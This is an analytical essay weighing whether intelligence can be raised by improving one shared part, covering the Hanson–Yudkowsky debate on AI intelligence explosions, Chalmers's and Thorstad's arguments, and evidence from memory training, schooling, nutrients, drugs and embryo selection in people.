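Hanson draws some of his evidence from other fields. In his 2014 essay *Irreducible Detail*, he argues that the world is full of detail that no simple theory can easily predict. Codebreakers have no general way to break every code, so they have to learn many specific facts about codes and their weaknesses. Investors can estimate the overall spread of future returns, but can rarely predict the return on a particular share. Ecologists understand natural selection, but cannot work out from it which species live in a particular forest. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, because most of what people have learned about it suggests that a mind needs many tools that are each useful only in some situations.

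Codes and share prices are poor comparisons. People design codes to resist attack, and investors who notice a pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears. Nobody redesigns grammar to stop a machine from learning it. The forest is a better comparison, because a brain also evolved and also has many parts that have adapted to one another.

Hanson also draws on the history of AI. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, he gives 15 reasons to doubt a local explosion, including that architecture had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research and that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the studies Hanson cites are much less conclusive than he makes them sound, and Muehlhauser agreed.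 For example, Hanson cites Hampshire's brain scans as evidence that many distinct modules contribute to each task and so explain the g factor. But Hampshire found only two networks, and Thomson's sampling model shows only that many independent modules could produce a g factor.

Hanson's best illustration is industry, which needed thousands of inventions and people in thousands of places to use them. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that industry was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a single object that a blacksmith could forge and carry into the town square.

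A reader responded with the example of the shipping container. Malcolm McLean, who made containers popular in the 1950s, treated the box, rather than the goods inside it, as the thing to be moved. This made it cheaper to ship bananas, televisions and shoes, without a separate invention for each. So a system can have thousands of parts, nearly all of which depend on the same thing. But the benefits took decades to arrive, because ports had to buy cranes and shipping companies had to buy new ships.

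### How much the modules share

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a mind has 1,000 modules that it uses equally, each with a quality of 100, and that its overall performance is the average quality:

P = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀₀₀) / 1,000.

If a system has 1,000 modules, each with a quality of 100, an engineer who improves one module by 10% raises the average from 100 to 100.01, a gain of 0.01%. To raise the average by 10%, she would have to improve all 1,000 modules by 10%, or make 100 of them twice as good.

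Now suppose the modules also depend on something they share, such as the speed of the hardware, so that

P = s × (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀₀₀) / 1,000,

where s starts at 1. Raising s by 10% raises performance by 10%, which is 1,000 times the gain from the same improvement to one module. This mind has just as many modules as before, and their qualities can still be entirely unrelated to one another.

Some cases fall in between. If the shared part accounts for only 1% of performance, and its contribution simply adds to that of the modules, a 10% improvement in it raises performance by 0.1%. If it accounts for half, the same improvement raises performance by 5%. The mind may also use some modules more than others. Improving a module that did 5% of the work would help 50 times as much as improving an average one.

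So Hanson's opponents can accept that a mind has thousands of modules, because the dispute is over how much the modules share. If they share a lot, having many modules makes the shared part more valuable. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes a similar point about companies. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves every process by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company.

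### What made humans more capable than chimpanzees

Yudkowsky has debated these questions with Hanson since 2008. He cites the range of things humans can do and how little evolution had to change to turn the minds of earlier apes into human minds.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would probably have appeared much sooner if a bigger brain had been enough. The whole change took only about five million years, and he sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before, even though natural selection works by trial and error.

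He also argues that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, because the brains of human ancestors grew while their algorithms improved. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for other organs.

This is good evidence that improvements to the brain continued to provide an advantage, but weaker evidence that the improvements were to something shared. Natural selection can act on many modules at once, and over five million years, or about 250,000 generations of 20 years each, it could have improved hundreds of them separately.

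Hanson agrees that human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly, but he thinks humans outcompeted other primates mainly because they could copy one another's discoveries. Once their brains had changed enough to allow this, knowledge built up over generations. A small change in the brain could therefore have had enormous effects without making anyone much better at solving problems alone.

Yudkowsky takes this explanation seriously and explores it with an imaginary population. The table gives a simple version, in which each person does one unit of thinking and can also use some percentage of everyone else's. The society's achievements depend on how much thinking its best-informed member can use.

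| Population | Percentage of others' thinking that each person can use | Units of thinking available to the best-informed person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

A thousand people who share a little achieve more than 100 million who share nothing. Among the 100 million, going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the result by a million, but going from 1% to perfect sharing multiplies it only by another hundred. If human history was like this, much of our advantage over chimpanzees came from starting to share, which can happen only once.

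Yudkowsky also counters that sharing knowledge is not enough. Chimpanzees with brain implants that passed skills directly between them would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He adds that people may be only just past the threshold for sharing knowledge, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and exchange thoughts directly.

Hanson's explanation also supports his opponents more than he acknowledges. The same ability to learn from other people improves many skills, such as hunting, cooking and boatbuilding. Each skill still needed its own discoveries, as Hanson says, but people did not have to evolve a separate way of learning each one.

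### Speed, memory and learning

Yudkowsky points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. Farming, science and computers made societies far more capable, but inventors' brains stayed much the same. An AI system could improve its own equivalents of brain size, neuron speed and low-level algorithms, and each improvement could affect every task the system does.

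Some shared parts matter more to intelligence than others. Yudkowsky expects less from speed than from better algorithms, noting that humans did not become the dominant species by evolving the fastest neurons. Among people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Differences in size would therefore explain about 9% of the variance in IQ even if the whole correlation were causal, and some of it may come from childhood nutrition or disease. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was nowhere near twice the average size but who did far more than twice as much science as an average person.

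The procedure by which a mind learns is a more promising candidate. A brick wall has thousands of separate bricks, but a brickmaker who improves the kiln makes all the later bricks better. In the same way, a mind's modules could be completely separate once they exist and still come from one learning procedure. If the quality of each module is

qᵢ = L × eᵢ,

where L is how good the procedure is and eᵢ is how much relevant experience the module has had, then raising L by 10% raises every qᵢ by 10%. It would do for a mind's skills what steroids do for the muscles in Alexander's example.

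Hanson anticipated this reply. He doubts there is such a thing as being better at learning in general, and thinks a project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Suppose there are 200 kinds, each of which produces five of the 1,000 modules. Improving one kind by 10% would raise average performance by only 0.05%, which is five times the gain from improving a single module but far less than 10%. Whether learning is one procedure or hundreds depends on how minds work, and nobody can determine it from the definition of intelligence.

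Finding a part of the brain that many tasks share does not make that part easy to improve. Another of Hanson's readers asked how hard it would be to make *StarCraft II*, a finished and complicated computer game, run 20% more efficiently. The programmers have already made the easy changes. Evolution may likewise have had more opportunity to improve the parts of the brain that every task uses than those that only a few tasks use.

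### Abilities that improve themselves

Unlike a mind's other abilities, its ability to improve modules can be used to improve all the rest. Suppose one of a mind's 1,000 modules does this work, and an engineer makes it good enough to improve each of the others by 10%. Overall performance hardly changes at first, but it is about 10% higher once the module has improved the other 999. At one week per module, that would take about 19 years, or a single week if the machine could make 1,000 copies of itself to work in parallel.

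The statistician I. J. Good described the most dramatic version of this idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers calls the crucial assumption a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

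Good's argument seems to need a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers shows that it doesn't. He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as programming. H is some other ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The argument then has two premises:

1. G amplifies itself, starting from people as they are now.
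2. A high enough level of G brings any given level of H.

Unless something prevents it, Chalmers concludes, both abilities will rise far above human levels.

To make the first premise exact, let G(x) be the amount of G that system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest amount of G that x could give to a system it created. G is self-amplifying if people can create something with more of it than they have,

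G′(people) > G(people),

and if, for any two systems a and b in the line of successors where G(a) > G(b),

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

The second condition, the proportionality thesis, is that a programmer who is 10% better than another can create a successor at least 10% better than anything the other could create.

Explosive growth follows. If people create a first system whose G is δ times their own, with δ greater than 1, that system can create a successor with at least δ times its own G. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If each generation's G is 10% higher than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

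H only has to track G loosely, meaning that for every level y of H, there must be some level x of G such that any system with more G than x has more H than y. Chalmers also weakens the premises so that the relations need to hold only among systems of one type, and only for as many generations as the increase requires. A system doesn't need to have H itself, as long as it can create others that do. For example, a programmer who plays chess badly can write a program that beats her.

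This is a better answer to Hanson than the claim that all modules share a common part. An engineer could start with one useful ability and let the machine use it to improve the rest. But Hanson can reply that G is not a single module either. He argues that both innovating and performing well across many fields take thousands of good modules. If he is right, improving G is as slow as improving intelligence, and people may be unable to build the first system that is better at G than they are.

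The argument also depends on how people measure G, as Chalmers acknowledges. Suppose four generations of machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each machine doubles the score of its creator, so the proportionality thesis holds. Measuring the same machines by the base-2 logarithm of the score gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ratio between generations then falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33, and the thesis fails. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with people's ordinary sense of intelligence.

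He considers other ways the argument could fail. People might already be close to the upper limit of intelligence, though he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. Programming ability might improve without improving other useful abilities. People or machines might decide not to create successors, which he considers the most likely obstacle.

Among the obstacles to self-amplification itself, he takes diminishing returns most seriously. If one generation is 10% better than the last, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. But he thinks returns are more likely to increase. He says the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

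### Whether the growth would last

Yudkowsky compares the question to one about nuclear reactors, though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom leads on average to k more neutrons that split atoms. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. With k below 1, the reaction would have died out.

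For a machine that improves itself, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k stays at 0.9, an initial gain of one unit leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10 units. That would be very useful to an engineer, though it is not an explosion. If k stays even slightly above 1, the gains keep growing until something stops them.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that growth fast enough for an intelligence explosion would not last. Unlike Hanson, he is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines could approach the human level. He thinks the prediction of an explosion is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad compares such models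 to a famous 1960 projection that the human population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He finds Chalmers's example of Turing unconvincing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers. These are good objections, and one example could not establish the proportionality thesis anyway.

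Thorstad expects slower growth mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into the work. By 2014, the same amount of research achieved about an eighteenth as much as it had in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

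Progress could still speed up if the amount of research grew faster than its difficulty. Bostrom describes the rate of improvement as effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If each generation of machines supplies 10% more effort but the next improvement is 20% harder, progress slows by about 8% per generation. If effort grows by 20% and difficulty by 10%, progress speeds up by about 9%. The drug and chip figures show that difficulty rises, but not how quickly a growing number of AI researchers could add effort.

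Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous, the remaining tenth would still take as long as before, so the program could be at most ten times as fast. Hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chip components also cannot keep shrinking once they are close to the size of atoms.

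His last objection is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

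The chess and Go results are less discouraging than they sound because researchers measured them in Elo points. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. As with Chalmers's thesis, the answer depends on the measure. Thorstad's case is stronger for drugs and transistors, which people can count.

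Thorstad's objections count against improvement that keeps accelerating until machines far surpass people. Even if all of them are correct, there could still be a single place to improve intelligence. A change that made a machine 10% better at everything would be extremely valuable, even if the next one took twice as much work. Hanson's argument would rule out even that first broad gain from a single change.

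### Hanson's premises after large language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about most of this before large language models existed, and they made predictions that we can compare with what happened. The outcome doesn't affect the definition of intelligence as an average. A model may also still do each task by combining many modules, which researchers can investigate by experimenting on its internal parts.

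Later evidence counts most against the premise that improvements have to come one module at a time. In the debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand. He agreed with its founder, Doug Lenat, that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance. Language models have since become far more capable than Cyc by learning from text, without needing its database. A single network can learn to translate, write programs and answer questions about law by practising one task, predicting the next token. This is strong evidence against Hanson's view that a machine would need hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

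In 2014 Hanson also thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are one of many signs that this estimate was much too long.

Hanson's premise that accumulated detail is valuable has held up better. Most of the knowledge in language models comes from text that people wrote over centuries. Yudkowsky had expected a good enough architecture to make much of this knowledge unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero gave his view some support in 2017, when it learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed for such rapid progress in narrow programs. The models with the widest range of abilities have relied heavily on human writing, so the detail matters as much as Hanson said. But one learning procedure can absorb it, so nobody has to add it piece by piece.

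Hanson was also closer to the truth about hardware. Yudkowsky once estimated that, with the right algorithms, a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson said that AI tends to succeed when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. AlexNet succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 largely because its developers trained it on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. For the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Somebody may yet find algorithms that need much less computing power, but nobody has built a human-level mind that could learn on a 2008 desktop.

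This success is a problem for Hanson's conclusion. If more hardware makes a model better at law, chemistry and programming, then hardware is a single place to improve many abilities, though an expensive one.

The evidence about architecture is mixed. One design, the transformer, suits a very wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky has since claimed that GPT-3 supports his side, because it was simpler and more general than even he had argued such systems would be. But it is hard to find a clear prediction of this in what he wrote during the debate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds more like Hanson's view.

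Hanson's doubts about a local explosion are the part of the argument that the rise of large models has weakened least. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to use such different designs that an improvement to one system would be hard to transfer to another, which would help the leading project pull ahead. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for cars and other technologies, so that developers could use one another's improvements. Designs have largely converged. A project that finds a better way to train transformers can use it for text, images and speech, but its rivals can do the same once they learn of it, and all of them need a great deal of hardware to benefit.

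## Attempts to raise general intelligence in people

If Hanson is right, improving one part of a mind should help only with the tasks that use that part. Researchers have tried to raise people's intelligence by training them, keeping them in school, correcting deficiencies, giving them drugs and passing electric currents through their heads. Each attempt tests whether changing one thing can raise performance on many unrelated tasks. To pass, an intervention has to improve abilities that weren't trained, and ideally the gain would last.

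### Memory training

People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of reasoning, so working memory was an obvious target for training. Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that such training raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge.

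Jaeggi and her colleagues trained people on the dual n-back. A player watches a square move from place to place while listening to a series of letters, and has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one n steps earlier. The program raises n as the player improves. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes four groups that trained for about 25 minutes a day, for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Afterwards they did better than untrained groups at repeating digits and at reasoning puzzles, and training accounted for 7% of the variance in the puzzle scores. The researchers also found that more training brought a larger gain in reasoning, as would be expected if training working memory improves reasoning.

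But the untrained groups did nothing between the two tests. People who have spent weeks on a demanding program may expect to improve and so try harder on the second test, which would be a placebo effect. Later researchers dealt with this by giving an "active" control group something else to practise.

In one such trial, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults did 20 sessions of either dual n-back or tracking moving objects. Both groups became much better at their own task and were still better six months later. Neither improved more than an untrained third group on any test they hadn't practiced, including intelligence tests and other tests of working memory.

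Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 87 publications containing 145 comparisons between trained and control groups. The table shows their results for nonverbal ability in adults, as reported in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*. The last column converts the n-back results to IQ points, where one standard deviation is 15 points.

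| Control group | All memory training, in standard deviations | N-back training, in standard deviations | N-back training, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Practised something else | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.3 |

The apparent gain from training fell by nearly half when the control group was also given something to do. The remaining gain is doubtful too. The five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and a single test of nonverbal ability. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose, and there is no obvious reason why doing other exercises should make people worse at the test. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in other abilities.

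Other kinds of training have done no better. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, combined earlier meta-analyses of training in memory, music, chess and video games, covering 21,968 people. Training improved performance on similar tasks, even after correcting for placebo effects. Far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones practiced, was negligible, and it disappeared after correcting for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

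Some researchers still disagree. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes far transfer as "still hotly debated", and *Can we enhance working memory?* lists several meta-analyses that did find transfer. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme reanalysed two of these and attributed their positive results to biased methods. Bogg and Lasecki (2015), in *Reliable gains?*, found that most n-back studies were too small to measure a modest effect reliably. Small samples are a reason to distrust the positive results, but they can also cause studies to miss a real effect.

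*Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* reports a recent trial with 89 children in which six sessions of memory training improved exact calculation but not estimation. Exact calculation requires a child to hold intermediate results in mind, so it uses the trained skill. If this result holds up, memory training might transfer only to tasks that use that skill.

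### Education

Years of schooling correlate with intelligence scores, partly because children with higher scores stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore used only studies with some way of separating the effect of schooling from this selection. It combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering 615,812 people and three study designs.

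| Who the researchers compared | People | Average age at the later test | Gain per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar early scores who then had different amounts of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People with more or less compulsory schooling because of a change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |

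In the 1950s and 1960s, Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but districts made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men who differed mainly in where they lived. Each extra year of schooling added about 3.7 points to the men's scores on the test they took when they entered military service.

The 5.2-point estimate needs more caution because it comes from children who were still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed such gains into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points).

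The estimate of 1.2 points has a different weakness, which is that early tests measure intelligence imperfectly. Suppose two pupils both score 110 at age 12, but one had a bad day and the other guessed well. The first is more likely to go to university and to score higher in later life, even if university has no effect on her score. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* found that the estimated effect of higher education shrank after allowing for such errors. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic variants associated with schooling and with intelligence to estimate a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. It also found that intelligence leads people to get more schooling.

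Together, these studies are good evidence that school raises test scores and that the gains last unusually well. In the studies of changes in the law, the effect was no smaller at age 71 than at 18. In the studies that controlled for early scores, it shrank from 2.2 points per year of school at age 18 to 0.5 at 83. Nobody knows whether each additional year adds as much as the one before, so the effect of 12 years of school can't be estimated by multiplying these figures by 12.

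Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether education raises g or a collection of separate skills, because most of the studies reported scores on particular tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had tried to find out from 1,091 Scots born in 1936, who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about 70. If education raised g, every score should have risen in proportion to its loading on g. They compared three models:

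- education affects the tests only through g;
- education affects g and also has a direct effect on a few tests;
- education has only direct effects on particular tests.

The third model fitted best. In that model, education was linked to seven of the ten scores, most strongly to remembering a story. It had no detectable link with the other three, which all came from tests of working memory: repeating digits backwards, putting letters and numbers in order, and recalling positions.

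This is moderate evidence against an effect on g. All three models fitted well, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation they all left unexplained. The participants took only one test as children, so the researchers could not measure how much their g had changed. An early effect on g could also have faded over the more than 50 years of jobs, illnesses and ageing since they left school.

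A gain on seven tests out of ten is still broad, but an engineer would want to know whether it had a single cause. Schools teach reading, arithmetic and much else separately, so the seven gains might just come from seven kinds of lesson. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention other possibilities, including that school teaches children to concentrate and control themselves. If concentration were responsible, someone might be able to teach it on its own and get much of the benefit. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* also suggests that school could develop reasoning and memory simply by demanding more of them than other activities do.

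### Gains that fade

Programmes for very young children have raised g itself, at least for a while. One American programme gave families of premature babies home visits and child care for the first three years. John Protzko reanalysed its randomised trial of 985 children. Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence* reports that the programme had raised g at age three, but no effect remained at ages five and eight.

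Protzko found that a gain in g also faded. The fading therefore cannot be due only to programmes teaching children to answer test questions without raising their underlying ability, which is how some psychologists had explained it. In an earlier meta-analysis, Protzko (2015) had found fading after almost every intervention where researchers later retested the children.

He suggests that intelligence adapts to the demands of a child's surroundings and declines when those demands ease, a view that UC Santa Barbara's *Nature Versus Nurture* calls the unidirectional reaction model. A weightlifter similarly loses muscle after he stops training. This view would also help explain why the effects of schooling last longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that people with more education go on to more complex jobs, which keep making demands on them.

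A gain in IQ can fade even if the children lose none of the ability they gained, because an IQ score compares a child with others of the same age, and the others may catch up when they start school. In that case, the programme would have made the children develop sooner without making them more able as adults.

### Nutrients, drugs and electric currents

Correcting iodine deficiency is the clearest case of a simple change with broad effects. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a developing brain needs. Reviews found that children from severely deficient areas scored about 12 to 13 IQ points lower on average than children who had enough iodine, though the areas may also have differed in other ways.

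Randomised trials give better evidence. In Albania, Michael Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) gave either iodine or a placebo to 310 iodine-deficient children aged 10 to 12. After 24 weeks, the children who got iodine did better on four of seven tests, including naming objects quickly and solving visual puzzles, though no one had trained them on either task. A trial in New Zealand found a smaller benefit in mildly deficient children. But in India and Thailand, the children of mildly deficient women who took iodine while pregnant did no better on tests at age five or six than children whose mothers took a placebo.

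Iodine supplements offer a way to raise intelligence, but only in children who lack iodine. Similarly, iron has improved test scores in children with anaemia, but that is no reason to expect much from giving it to children who already have enough.

Stimulants might do more for healthy people, because they do not work by correcting a deficiency. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults of three drugs prescribed for sleep or attention disorders. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. These were the effects of single doses, so they provide little evidence about lasting improvement.

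Better attention did not help much with a more complicated problem. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people the same three drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. The drugs motivated people to spend longer and try more combinations, but they were no more likely to find the best set, and the value of their choices fell.

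Experimenters have also passed weak electric currents through the scalp. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking. In another experiment, people took an IQ test twice, and those given real stimulation over the front of the brain improved less than those given a sham version. Some researchers think pooling studies with different currents and electrode positions hides real effects, but nobody has shown a dependable gain in overall ability.

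Haier (2023), in *The Holy Grail*, concludes that there is "no proven way to enhance intelligence". Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call education the most consistent, robust and durable method yet found for raising it. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob define intelligence as the score on a cognitive test. The evidence that education raises g is much weaker.

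### Genes and embryo selection

Nobody has found a common genetic variant with a large effect on intelligence, though Haier thinks changing certain genes might increase it dramatically. James Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the DNA of 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants associated with years of schooling. Each copy of a typical variant was associated with only 1.7 extra weeks of school, so editing one variant would make no noticeable difference.

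Researchers can still add up the many variants a person has, each weighted by its estimated effect, to get a polygenic score. Scores from Lee's study accounted for 7 to 10% of the variance in performance on cognitive tests. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest score. This selects on thousands of variants at once without anyone needing to know what any of them does.

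The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly

15 × √(R²/2) × m(n).

Here R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is divided by 2 because siblings' scores have only about half the variance of unrelated people's scores. m(n) is how far the highest of n random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

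| Variance that the score explains | Two embryos | Five embryos | Ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 20% | 2.7 points | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |

Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten adds only about a third to the gain. A score would have to explain four times as much of the variance to double the gain.

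These figures are optimistic for two reasons. Some embryos do not lead to a birth, which leaves fewer to choose from. Part of a score's predictive power also comes from the home that parents with certain genes provide, not from the child's own genes. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so choosing between them cannot capture that part. For years of schooling, the score's effect is roughly half as large in comparisons between siblings.

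Companies already sell tests that predict the IQ of embryos. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect was promising a gain of more than six IQ points. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering IQ predictions for up to $50,000. Shai Carmi, a geneticist who has studied embryo selection, told the *Journal* that parents could expect an average gain of three or four points over picking an embryo at random.

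Individual results also vary widely around the average. In a 2019 study of 28 large families with adult children, Carmi and his colleagues found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families. Genetic scores predict IQ less well than they predict height.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that polygenic testing of embryos was not ready for clinical use. Most of the data comes from people of European ancestry, so the scores work less well for everyone else. The geneticist Sasha Gusev has warned that parents who choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ might unknowingly choose a higher risk of autism, because some of the same variants affect both. All the IQ figures are predictions from scores, not measurements of children born from selected embryos.

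### Why people have not already evolved to be smarter

If a pill or a few changed genes could make people more intelligent without any drawback, natural selection would probably have produced the same effect long ago. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) base a test for any proposed enhancement on this reasoning, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?"

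The challenge does not apply in the same way to repairs. A mechanic can replace a broken fan belt without being able to design a better engine. Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as something that improves a part of the body or mind beyond its normal healthy state, or adds a new capacity, so giving iodine to a deficient child is a repair. They describe three kinds of answer to the challenge, and an enhancement needs at least one.

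Evolution may have limited human brain growth because of constraints that have since weakened. Brains use a lot of energy, and a newborn's uses 60% of the body's total. More brain tissue or mental activity might once have meant starvation, but many people today would be glad to burn more calories. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, and caesarean sections partly remove that limit. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that slightly increasing brain growth before or after birth could be an improvement today.

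They make a similar case for drugs that help people concentrate. Hunter-gatherers who ignored everything around them would have missed approaching predators, whereas an accountant can do so safely. They are more cautious about using stimulants to replace sleep. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could sleep less, but sleep has other functions that scientists do not fully understand.

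Another answer is that people want something different from what natural selection favours. People find contraceptives useful even though they reduce the number of children, and someone might value mathematical ability even if it did nothing for reproduction. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that a supporter of an enhancement who gives this answer should be able to say how it would reduce reproduction. Otherwise, it could do so by causing something the supporter would hate, such as a serious illness.

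The remaining answer is that natural selection could not produce the change, or has not had time to. Cells cannot make silicon chips, for example. Sometimes every small step towards a better design makes things worse. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may be unable to remove the organ gradually, although a surgeon can remove it all at once. Selection is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation increasing fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

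This last point applies well to embryo selection. A variant that adds a tiny fraction of an IQ point probably has an even smaller effect on how many children people have. Natural selection could therefore leave thousands of slightly helpful variants uncommon, so couples choosing among embryos would still have room for improvement. But if the same variants increase the risk of autism or other conditions, natural selection may have kept them uncommon for that reason.

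The challenge is good for finding weak proposals, but it is easy to meet it by inventing a plausible story about life on the savannah. Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge that meeting the challenge removes only one reason to expect failure. Dextroamphetamine can reasonably be said to meet it, since concentration matters more than it used to, but the drug still did not make healthy people better at filling the bag.

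### Common cause or many parts

The failure of memory training is consistent with the idea of a common cause. Protzko (2016), in *Effects of cognitive training on the structure of intelligence*, points out that the standard hierarchical model of g predicts this failure. In that model, narrower abilities such as working memory do not affect g, so training one of them should leave everything else unchanged.

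Mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, predicts some transfer, though possibly too little to notice. In the earlier example with ten abilities, raising the limit on one ability caused each of the others to gain about a fifth as much as that ability did. At that ratio, training that raised working memory by 0.3 standard deviations would eventually raise each of the others by about 0.06. Researchers would need roughly 5,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference, and most training studies have had a few dozen.

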